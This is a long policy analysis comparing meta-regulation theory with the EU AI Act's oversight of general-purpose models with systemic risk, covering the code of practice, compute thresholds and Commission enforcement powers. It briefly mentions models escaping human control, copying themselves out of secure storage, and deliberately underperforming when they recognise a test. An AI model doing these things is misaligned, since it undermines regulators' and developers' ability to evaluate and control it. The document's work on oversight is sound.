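# Public oversight of systemic risk from general-purpose AI models, compared with the supervision of very large online platforms

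## Supervising how companies manage risk

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, can perform many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. Few governments have written detailed technical rules for making such models safe. The laws that exist mostly require the developer, the company that makes a model and places it on the market, to assess severe risks, reduce them and keep records of both. A public authority then checks the work. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach to the most capable models, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 takes a similar one to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

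Both laws use the term "systemic risk", which comes from finance, where it means the danger that one bank's failure spreads to others until the whole system stops working. After the 2008 crisis, financial regulators responded to that danger with buffers and stress tests, and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes adapting these to AI. The EU laws use the term more loosely, for large-scale harm to society, whether or not one company's failure brings down others.

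### The regulator's problem

To write a rule that tells developers how to build a safe model, a regulator must know how to build one, and developers usually know far more about this. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, add that regulation works by generalising, and that a product standard assumes a fairly stable class of products whose problems have known causes. AI models differ in their design, training data and uses, and developers keep changing them. Even a rule with an obvious purpose can fail to achieve it. For example, if a regulator bans racial variables from a model's inputs, the model may still learn to discriminate from zip codes, which correlate with race.

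The authority may not know which models exist. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators have no independent way to find out what systems a developer runs internally, what those systems can do or what staff use them for. To show that a law covers a system, the authority needs facts such as how much computing power was used to train it, but it often cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law covers the system.

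Developers should not be left to decide for themselves how to manage risk. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) assume in *Management-Based Regulation* that companies can generally work out how to reduce a harm more cheaply than government can, but lack the motive to spend money on public benefits or to reveal what they know. A food company has good commercial reasons not to make its customers ill, but those reasons cover only part of the public's interest in safe food. Managers even miss some safety improvements that would pay for themselves, because the expected gain does not justify the search.

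### Ways to design a safety rule

Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which government steps in: planning, acting or output.

Prescribed measures apply at the acting stage. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a rule requiring a chatbot to respond to a request for self-harm instructions with information about a crisis hotline. Such a rule is easy to understand and check, but it covers only the problem its drafters thought of and gives companies little reason to look for a better solution.

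Rules that require an outcome apply at the output stage. A workplace rule, for example, may limit workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical and let the employer choose how to stay under the limit. Such rules work only if the authority can measure the result at a reasonable cost. Coglianese and Crum think that an AI-assisted braking system in a car could reasonably be given the same performance test as any other brake. With a general-purpose model, however, there is no obvious end to the uses that would need testing.

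Rules that require risk management apply at the planning stage. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued such rules for meat and poultry plants, under a system called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). Its inspectors had relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not reveal microbes. Under the new system, each plant charts its process from the arrival of the food, identifies the hazards at every stage and picks the points where it can control them. For each point, the plant sets a limit, decides how often to check it and writes down what it will do when a check fails. The plant chooses its limits and methods, but the department's inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

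Coglianese and Crum want something similar for AI. A developer would document what its system is for and how it could fail, run hostile tests on it, monitor it after release, and open its files to regulators or outside auditors. They suggest that an outside review of one company's plan might have prompted more night-time testing before a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. This suggestion relies on hindsight, but it illustrates the purpose of an outside review.

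In co-regulation, industry and public authorities write the rules together, often as a code that has legal effects. For instance, developers helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and a developer can follow the code to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

Licensing controls when a company may go ahead. Nobody may run a nuclear power plant without a licence, for example. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a gradual route towards something comparable for AI. Developers would first notify the authority of their largest training runs, later submit a structured case that a run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually wait for approval, as companies already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Licensing would not remove the gap in knowledge, because officials would still have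 to judge whether the case was sound, but the developer would have to wait until it had convinced them.

A legislature can combine co-regulation or licensing with any of the other designs. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice among prescribed measures, required outcomes and required management depends on how cheaply the authority can measure the harm and on how much the regulated companies differ from one another and change over time. They favour required outcomes when the harm is cheap to measure, and prescribed measures when the companies are similar and their technology is stable. The case for required management is strongest when neither condition holds.

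General-purpose models fit that last description fairly well, though for a different reason than food plants do. Food plants vary widely, whereas the few companies that make the most capable models use broadly similar methods. With models, the variety comes from how people use them and how fast they change. The risks are also harder to measure than most factory hazards, because there is no accident rate to track for a catastrophe that has never happened.

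A legislature that requires companies to manage risk still has to decide how much to require. Under the Massachusetts toxics law that Coglianese and Lazer studied, firms using large quantities of toxic chemicals had to write a plan for using less, and a state-authorised planner had to certify it. The firms did not have to carry out the plan, and the public could not see it. Federal rules on chemical accidents were stricter, requiring companies to put their safety procedures into practice, certify them every year and arrange an audit every three years. Legislatures face the same choice with an AI developer's safety framework, which sets out how the developer assesses severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. They can require the developer to publish its framework, or they can impose the much stronger duty to follow it.

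### Meta-regulation and self-regulation

Coglianese and Lazer call required risk management "management-based regulation", while many scholars prefer "meta-regulation". Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, treats both terms as names for deliberate efforts to induce private firms to create their own internal regulations. Parker (2002), in *Meta-regulation*, a chapter of *The Open Corporation*, puts more emphasis on the regulator's role. In Parker's account, the law adds a "triple loop" that forces companies to evaluate their own self-regulation and report on it, so that regulatory agencies can judge whether the real goals, such as safe workplaces, are any closer. Together, these accounts describe a system in which companies design and run their own risk controls and a regulator supervises those controls.

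Some writers use the word more broadly. Peter Grabosky, in a chapter of *Regulatory Theory* (2017), edited by Drahos, describes one use that refers to the routine review of government's own rule-making, and another that includes pressure on companies from insurers, banks, large customers and campaigners. The narrower sense, in which a public authority supervises a company's controls, is the one that fits the EU laws.

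In *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation*, Coglianese and Mendelson (2010) treat the two strategies as separate alternatives to conventional command-and-control rules. In pure self-regulation, an industry sets its own standards and no public authority can enforce them. An agreement among the leading AI developers would be pure self-regulation, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that it would not bind them. A safety framework that a developer publishes voluntarily is also self-regulation, but it becomes part of meta-regulation once an authority can demand it, find it inadequate and order a change.

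Legal powers are not enough if regulators don't use them. Coglianese's 2020 article reviews a book by Fiona Simon that criticises meta-regulation on the evidence of Australian electricity regulation. The regulators in Simon's case study were passive, defensive and weak, so Coglianese argues that the book describes "regulatory abdication" rather than a failure of meta-regulation. The distinction is fair, but it makes the theory suspiciously hard to refute, since a defender can reclassify any failure as abdication. Gilad (2010), in *It runs in the family*, offers a more useful test by naming the conditions for success, which are high regulatory capacity, a stable agenda and political support. Gilad calls this combination rare.

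Even an active regulator can end up supervising paperwork. *What do we talk about when we talk about risk?* (Griffin, 2024) draws on the accounting scholar Michael Power to explain how. Companies adapt the systems they already use for commercial risks, and those systems gradually come to protect the company from accusations of poor risk management. Good documentation then comes to matter more than a safer product. Companies also tend to pick the risks and remedies that disturb their business least. *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (Parker, 2021) objects that meta-regulation has often shrunk to a private exchange between one regulator and one company, in which the regulator merely "risk-manages" the company's risk management. The version Parker set out almost twenty years earlier, in *The Open Corporation*, gave unions, campaigners and other outsiders a part in challenging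 the company's decisions.

### The enforcement pyramid

A supervisor that finds a company's controls inadequate has to decide how forcefully to respond. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) addressed a long dispute over whether companies obey only under threat of punishment or can be persuaded to comply. Each side was right about some companies some of the time, and a single company can be motivated both by fear of punishment and by a willingness to comply.

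Their answer was a pyramid of measures. In Parker's summary, the base consists of advice, persuasion and education. The next levels are negotiation and settlement, then notices, warning letters and administrative penalties, then civil penalties, then criminal prosecution. The peak is the loss of the company's licence. The regulator normally starts at the base, even when the matter is serious. It moves up when a milder measure has failed and back down when the company puts things right.

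In a chapter of the Drahos volume, John Braithwaite gives the example of an inspector who finds an offence and imposes no penalty, but makes sure the manager understands that a second offence will go to the prosecutors. If a prosecution follows, the manager is likely to see it as fair, and people who regard enforcement as fair comply more readily.

The threat of the most severe sanction is much of the reason companies respond to milder ones. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, calls an agency with such powers a "Benign Big Gun", which can speak softly because it carries big sticks, along with a range of smaller ones. A company that expects every refusal to bring something worse has reason to settle early, and may compensate victims or install a new compliance system at its own expense. The authority then needs to punish only a few companies. Without a credible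 threat of severe sanctions, a company that calculates its costs can ignore every warning. The authority also needs intermediate sanctions, because if its only serious one is to take a product off the market, it is unlikely to use it over an incomplete report, and the company knows this.

Some companies fail to comply because their managers do not know how, and neither conversation nor fines will fix that. Braithwaite gives the example of a nuclear plant manager who lacks the necessary engineering knowledge and has to leave the job; if the whole management is incompetent, the company must lose its licence. This part of the theory is hard to apply to AI because methods for controlling the most capable models are still imperfect. A developer may be willing, well funded and competent by industry standards and still be unable to make a model safe.

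Negotiation also gives companies a chance to win over the regulator. Braithwaite recalls that Robert McComas, the chairman of Australia's Trade Practices Commission and a former director of the country's largest tobacco company, negotiated a corrective advertisement with the Tobacco Institute. The new advertisement claimed that passive smoking was not a proven danger to health. A federation of consumer groups challenged it in the Federal Court, which found that it broke the commission's own statute. As a remedy for this kind of capture, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to take part in the negotiations, and they devoted a chapter of their book to the idea. Mascini (2013) complains in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* that later writers mostly kept the pyramid and dropped the rest.

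### Ex ante and ex post powers

An ex ante power is one that a regulator can use before a company releases a product or before harm occurs. The power to approve or refuse a training run is an example. An ex post power is one that a regulator can use after a suspected breach or harm, such as the power to fine a company for breaking the law. A court's power to award damages to an injured person is also ex post.

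Ex post powers also affect how companies behave in advance, because companies try to avoid penalties. Coglianese and Nash (2015), in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe this as the standard model of regulation, in which threatened penalties raise the expected cost of bad behaviour. However, Coglianese and Lazer note that the prospect of paying damages is sometimes too weak on its own to make firms take enough care, especially with problems such as pollution. A company also cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than everything it owns.

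Many powers lie between the two. American law has long required government inspectors to be on site while meat plants operate, before the meat reaches anyone. Under HACCP, a plant can start work without approval of its safety plan, but inspectors can find the plan inadequate before anyone falls ill. Federal and state environmental officials may arrive unannounced at a chemical facility to see whether the company has a proper risk plan and follows it. Companies don't have to wait for any of these checks before starting work, and officials can carry them out before an accident happens. The nearest equivalents for AI are demanding a developer's documents and testing a model that people are already using.

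The labels "ex ante" and "ex post" are confusing because release and harm happen at different times. A test of a model already on the market comes after release but may come before any harm. A company's duty and the regulator's power can also begin at different times. A law may require a developer to assess a model before release without letting the authority examine the assessment until later, so the duty is ex ante but the supervision is not. Release may also be the wrong starting point, because a developer can use a new model internally long before selling it, and a power that begins at release comes too late for anything that goes wrong in that period.

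## What the EU AI Act asks of developers of the most capable models

A developer's duties under the AI Act can begin while a model is still in training. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. The safety duties apply only to developers of models with systemic risk.

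### Which models have systemic risk

The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the model. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers from March 2025, gives the examples of a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and an autonomous model that escapes human control.

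This definition depends on how good the best models are at the time. A model can drop out of the category only because its competitors have improved. It may be no less dangerous than before, although the Commission expects that society may also adapt to more advanced models.

Comparing capabilities takes time and expertise, so as a shortcut the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion additions or multiplications). In 2025 the Commission estimated that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, but it was still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended to July 2026.

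A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model passes the threshold, or once the developer knows that it will. Because companies reserve hardware well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate whether a model will pass the threshold before they start a large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from data. Notification helps officials learn which models exist, but it relies on developers to come forward. If the Commission learns of an unreported model another way, it can still designate the model as posing systemic risk.

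The developer can contest the classification with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The developer generally cannot rely on its safety measures, because a model with good safeguards still presents a systemic risk, even if that risk is acceptable. The duties apply as soon as the model meets the condition and end only if the Commission accepts the developer's argument.

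The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It looks at factors such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools the model can use. Open-source models are not exempt from the systemic-risk duties. The duties can also apply to a model that a company uses only internally, since it can count as being on the market if it is essential to a service sold in the EU.

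Developers update their models constantly, which makes it hard to say when an update counts as a new model. For now, the Commission treats every version that a developer derives from the same large pre-training run as one model. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission chose this approach for legal certainty. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and this deadline may also apply to a product launched under a new name in 2026 if it comes from the same pre-training run as an earlier model. Outsiders may be unable to tell which deadline applies, because that can depend on unpublished details of the training.

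### Estimating training compute

Developers may estimate training compute from the hardware they used or from the design of the model. A common estimate of the second kind is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the small pieces developers divide the data into. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

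Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, give the figures for ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. The largest has 98 billion parameters, and the training data came to 771 billion tokens:

6 × (98 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 4.5 × 10^23

That is about 4.5% of the threshold. The estimate assumes that the developer went through the data once, and a second pass would double it. Qureshi and colleagues report a total of 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters. This looks like a mistake, because the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations for one pass, so the small model would have needed more than 160 passes to reach that total. The total would fit the largest model after about 2.4 passes.

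Language models use far more data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) put the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. With that much data, a model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The formula also leaves out some computing that the Commission counts. For example, if a developer uses one model to generate private training data for another, the computing used to generate the data counts toward the second model's total, but the computing used to train the first model does not.

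Caputo worried that the threshold would soon measure the wrong thing. In early 2025, larger pre-training runs seemed to be bringing smaller gains, while developers were getting better results by having models reason for longer before answering. That computation happens when someone uses the model, so it does not obviously count as training. The Commission can still designate a highly capable model that falls below the threshold, but Caputo expected officials to rely on the threshold because it is a clear cut-off. This weakness mainly affects which models enter the category. Under the code of practice, developers of models already in the category are supposed to consider the computing power available during use as well.

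### Biological models outside the definition

A model can have systemic risk under the Act only if it is general-purpose, and Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 probably isn't. ESM3 also falls well short of the compute threshold.

A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence or structure, or keywords describing its function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to design new proteins, including for vaccines and treatments, but someone could also use it to help make a biological weapon. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They based these ratings on the model's documentation and did not test them. They also cite other researchers who think current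 biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that has "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 performs many tasks, but all involve proteins. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, support different conclusions about whether it qualifies. One suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. Another gives models that produce text, audio, images or video as the typical case.

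The Commission's guidelines adopt the narrower interpretation. They normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. They exclude models built only for chess, weather or physical systems. ESM3 neither takes in nor produces human language. Its smallest version worries Qureshi and colleagues most because anyone can download it. That version probably misses the compute criterion as well, since it would have to be trained on nearly 12 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 operations.

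Qureshi and colleagues point out that the Act's criteria for designating a model mention biological sequences as a type of input or output, which suggests that legislators had biological risks in mind. This is some, but not strong, evidence for their reading. A general chatbot can process biological sequences too, so the criterion would still have a purpose if the Act covered only models that use language.

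They suggest that the Commission read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3, preferably while revising its guidelines to match. The guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could change them without new legislation. But a broader reading could subject many scientific models, including harmless ones, to the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. They also propose amending the Act to let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose, which would be slower but more precise. They mention export controls and the EU's proposed Biotech Act as other ways to cover such tools.

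### From four duties to a code

Article 55 of the Act lists four duties for developers of models in this category. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release and use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack and theft.

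These duties are very general, so a developer may not know how much testing is enough. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides the detail in a safety and security chapter with ten commitments.

A signatory first writes a safety framework. In it, the company must set risk levels and the protections for each, state who is responsible, and estimate when it expects to build a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The AI Office then receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

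A signatory commits to carrying out its plan, unlike firms under the Massachusetts toxics law. At least once a year after release, the signatory must review whether the framework is still adequate and record any times it failed to follow it, and why.

The company then identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which of them the model presents. For each risk, it sets out scenarios in which the harm could happen.

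To analyse a risk, the company gathers outside evidence, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical". Testers should try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as criminals seeking to misuse the model would. They must also guard against a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly. Samwald and colleagues suggest that testers need at least 20 business days for most risks. This minimum is useful because a company in a hurry to launch could otherwise rush through every required test in a few days and do them poorly.

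### Deciding whether a model is safe enough

The developer must define measurable tiers for each of the four mandatory risks, based mainly on what a model can do. For instance, it might set one tier for a model that can explain published biology and a higher one for a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The developer explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its protections fail.

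Under the chapter's strictest rule, the company may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model if the risk is not acceptable. It must add protections and assess the risks again, and where necessary it must restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. However, the code sets no maximum level of risk. Each company sets its own limits, as American meat plants do, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach different decisions. The companies also have nothing to measure that is as easy to count as the bacteria on a carcass.

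Protections include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, blocking harmful requests and giving access first to a small group of vetted users. They must withstand people who try to defeat them. For security, the company names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and criminal groups with about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million. The company must also include any other attackers it expects, such as a foreign government. It can skip the security commitment if the public can already download a more capable model, presumably because a thief would then gain little.

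The code also covers how the company is organised. One way to meet the commitment is to have a board committee oversee the risk work and to have a senior manager who does not also run research or product development take charge of monitoring it. The company must promote a healthy risk culture, and the code's listed signs of one include not punishing staff who give authorities well-founded information about systemic risks.

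### The model report and outside testing

Before release, the company writes a model report for the AI Office. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that explanation. It contains the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, so officials can judge the tests themselves. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

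The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. Officials may then receive the full evidence on a model's safety after the public has started using it. In either case, the company can release the model without waiting for a reply, unlike under a licensing system. The Commission encourages informal contact during training, so officials may know a good deal about a model before the report arrives if the company cooperates.

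The public sees less, because a company publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove commercially sensitive information.

Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. They cannot depend on the company financially or be under its control, and the company must explain why it chose them. If the company searches early and still finds nobody qualified, it can proceed without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

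A company can also skip outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, so the exception should not help a company that has just built its most capable model. But the reference model may never have gone through the full assessment, because it can be one that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, as long as the company knows it well and has no good reason to think it unsafe.

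### After release

Once a model is on the market, the company has to keep watching for signs that the risk is no longer acceptable. It can collect reports from users, pay people to find flaws or search public forums for evidence of misuse. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety restrictions. The company promises not to retaliate against these evaluators if they follow basic rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

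When new evidence undermines the case for the model's safety, the company must update its report. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. If the company plans a change that affects the safety case, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm to which the model contributed, directly or indirectly:

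| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model or a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply when the company reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. The root cause analysis can come later. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

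The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, not when the incident happens. This is fair to a company that could not have known, but a company with poor monitoring may report very late without missing a deadline. The duty to monitor is therefore at least as important as the length of the reporting period. Samwald and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They note that evidence may disappear before anyone learns of an incident, and they require companies to keep relevant records in advance.

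### Who wrote the code

The idea of a code came late in the negotiations over the Act. The European Parliament wanted to write duties for the makers of large models into the law. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead. The final Act combines the two approaches. It sets broad duties, and a voluntary code explains how companies can meet them.

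Independent experts wrote the code, and the AI Office organised the work. Nine of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led the groups that drafted the safety chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

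Developers had a more direct role in this process than other interested groups. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite them to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society groups, academics and other companies "may support the process". The AI Office also held workshops for developers alone, in addition to the meetings open to everyone. This access carries the risk of capture that worried Ayres and Braithwaite, because the companies were helping to shape the standard by which officials would later judge them.

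On the other hand, the experts needed the developers' knowledge, and a code that no developer would sign would have been of little use. The experts drafted the code, and other participants could comment on every draft. The meetings were structured to give developers more opportunity than other participants to influence the text, but that structure doesn't show how far developers used the opportunity or whether they weakened the code.

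The Act says a code should include performance indicators "as appropriate", and the second draft of the code contained them. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped them, told participants not to expect them back, and said it had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. That is a reasonable choice if nobody yet knows how to measure safety well, but it leaves the AI Office more dependent on what companies write about themselves. The number of commitments for models with systemic risk also fell, from sixteen in the third draft to ten in the final version. This number is a poor guide to how strict the code is, because each commitment contains several measures.

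The list of risks raised a more fundamental question about how far the experts should go in interpreting "systemic risk". The AI Office itself raised this in a note in the second draft, where it pointed out that the Act already defines the term and suggested that such interpretation might belong in official guidelines. The final list of four mandatory risks is much narrower than the Act's definition, which also mentions public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The list leaves out large-scale discrimination, for example.

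The short list can be defended on the ground that companies must still look for other risks. The code includes discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and the concentration of power among the examples they should draw on, and the model report must describe how they carried out the search. But the code is less strict about these risks than about those on the list. A company can decide that discrimination is irrelevant to its model, but not that cyberattacks are. If it does identify a risk outside the list, it may use other criteria where measurable tiers are unsuitable. How much the narrow list matters will therefore depend on whether the AI Office challenges companies that search and find no other risks.

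### What signing changes

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. The AI Office can still find that a signatory that follows the code has broken the law. A harmonised European standard would have a stronger effect, because a company that followed one would be legally presumed to comply. No such standard yet exists for these duties.

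Signing the code of practice has practical advantages. The AI Office can focus on whether the company keeps its commitments, and the Commission may count them in the company's favour when it sets a fine. The Commission also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that could not implement everything at once as acting in good faith.

A company that refuses to sign the code has the same legal duties as one that signs. Under Article 55, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" and explain to the Commission why its methods are good enough. It can expect more requests for information, since officials have no agreed text to compare its work against. This may be worth the trouble for a company with a better method of managing risk, but signing is easier for most.

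The original Act also let the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU, although the practical effect was never entirely clear. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, removed that power. The Commission can still impose common rules if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. It plans to consider updating the code at least every two years, or sooner if large-scale, irreversible harm is imminent.

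In September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter reaches fewer companies than that number suggests, because it matters only to the few that make the most advanced models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only that chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign any of the code, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. If Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it will have to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

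## The Commission's powers over AI developers

The European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, a task it entrusts to the AI Office under Article 88. National authorities supervise most other AI products and may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when they need help. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sees an advantage in a single enforcer, because dividing the enforcement of EU privacy law among 27 national authorities has slowed it. But no other authority can step in if the AI Office is slow or reluctant to act.

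Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not compel developers to answer questions or fine them until 2 August 2026. It still cannot enforce the rules for models released before August 2025, because their developers have until August 2027 to comply.

During the first year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says the office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient. This approach resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

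The Act left many procedural details to the Commission, which settled them in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 of 20 July 2026. An implementing regulation sets out how to apply an existing law and cannot add to it. This one came into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers did. The Commission had consulted on a draft from 12 March to 9 April, according to the law firm CMS in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Two of the replies show the main disagreements. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted narrower powers and stronger rights for developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, mostly wanted the powers kept or extended (Uuk, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026).

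### Models that are not yet on the market

The Commission has no general power to approve a model before its launch. It is less clear whether it can investigate an unreleased model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. In an overview of the enforcement rules, the Future of Life Institute also reads the Act as covering only developers that place a model on the EU market.

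Taken literally, the definition excludes most unreleased models from the Commission's powers. But the duty to notify the Commission of a model can arise long before release, and that duty would make little sense if the law did not cover unreleased models. A company that already sells one model in the EU is also a developer under the Act, whatever the status of its next model. It remains unclear whether the Commission's powers cover unreleased models, and the answer may differ from one power to another.

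### How a case begins

Under Article 89, the AI Office may take the steps necessary to monitor whether developers comply with the Act and whether signatories keep to the code of practice. It does not need a complaint, or even a suspicion, to do so. Monitoring can start before a model is released, since signatories send the office their safety frameworks while the model is still in development. However, the office has to use one of its other powers to compel an answer.

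Companies that build products on another company's model have a right to complain about its developer. They are useful informants because they work with the model every day and receive technical documents that the public does not see. A complaint must give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) allows complaints about any of the developer's duties, including the safety duties for models with systemic risk. The channel covers only developers that have already placed the model on the EU market, so it cannot be used to stop a first launch.

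Complainants have to identify themselves, although the Commission promises confidentiality. Uuk pointed out that a small company may depend on the developer it is complaining about, and that the developer could raise its prices or cut off the company's access. Uuk wanted the implementing regulation to treat a complainant's identity as confidential by default. The final text protects "business secrets or other confidential information" but does not mention identity, so whether it protects a complainant's identity depends on whether the Commission counts that as "other confidential information".

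Ordinary users have no direct right to complain to the Commission about a model. The Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to anyone but excludes breaches of the rules for models. The Future of Life Institute suggests that a person could complain to a national authority, which might then ask the Commission to act, but accepts that this reading of the law is unconfirmed. This route would also require a working national authority, and in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing (Marcelin, 2026). People who work with a developer can report violations anonymously through the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

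A case can also begin with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel may send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and the panel's rules require at least a simple majority of members (31 of the 60) to support it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

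The panel can act before harm occurs, and Article 90 does not mention whether a model has been released. In practice, though, the experts would first have to find out about an unreleased model. They can ask the Commission to demand information on their behalf, but they need to know enough to justify the request.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission may demand the documentation that the Act requires a developer to keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. The AI Office may, but need not, hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending the request. Each request must specify the information required, set a deadline, and state the legal basis, the purpose and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply for it, but the developer remains responsible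 for what they supply.

The power to request documents is probably the easiest formal power for the Commission to use before a model is released. By then, the developer should have documents about its tests and safeguards, and the Commission could argue that it needs them to check whether the developer met the duties that applied during training. The developer could reply that the law does not yet cover the model.

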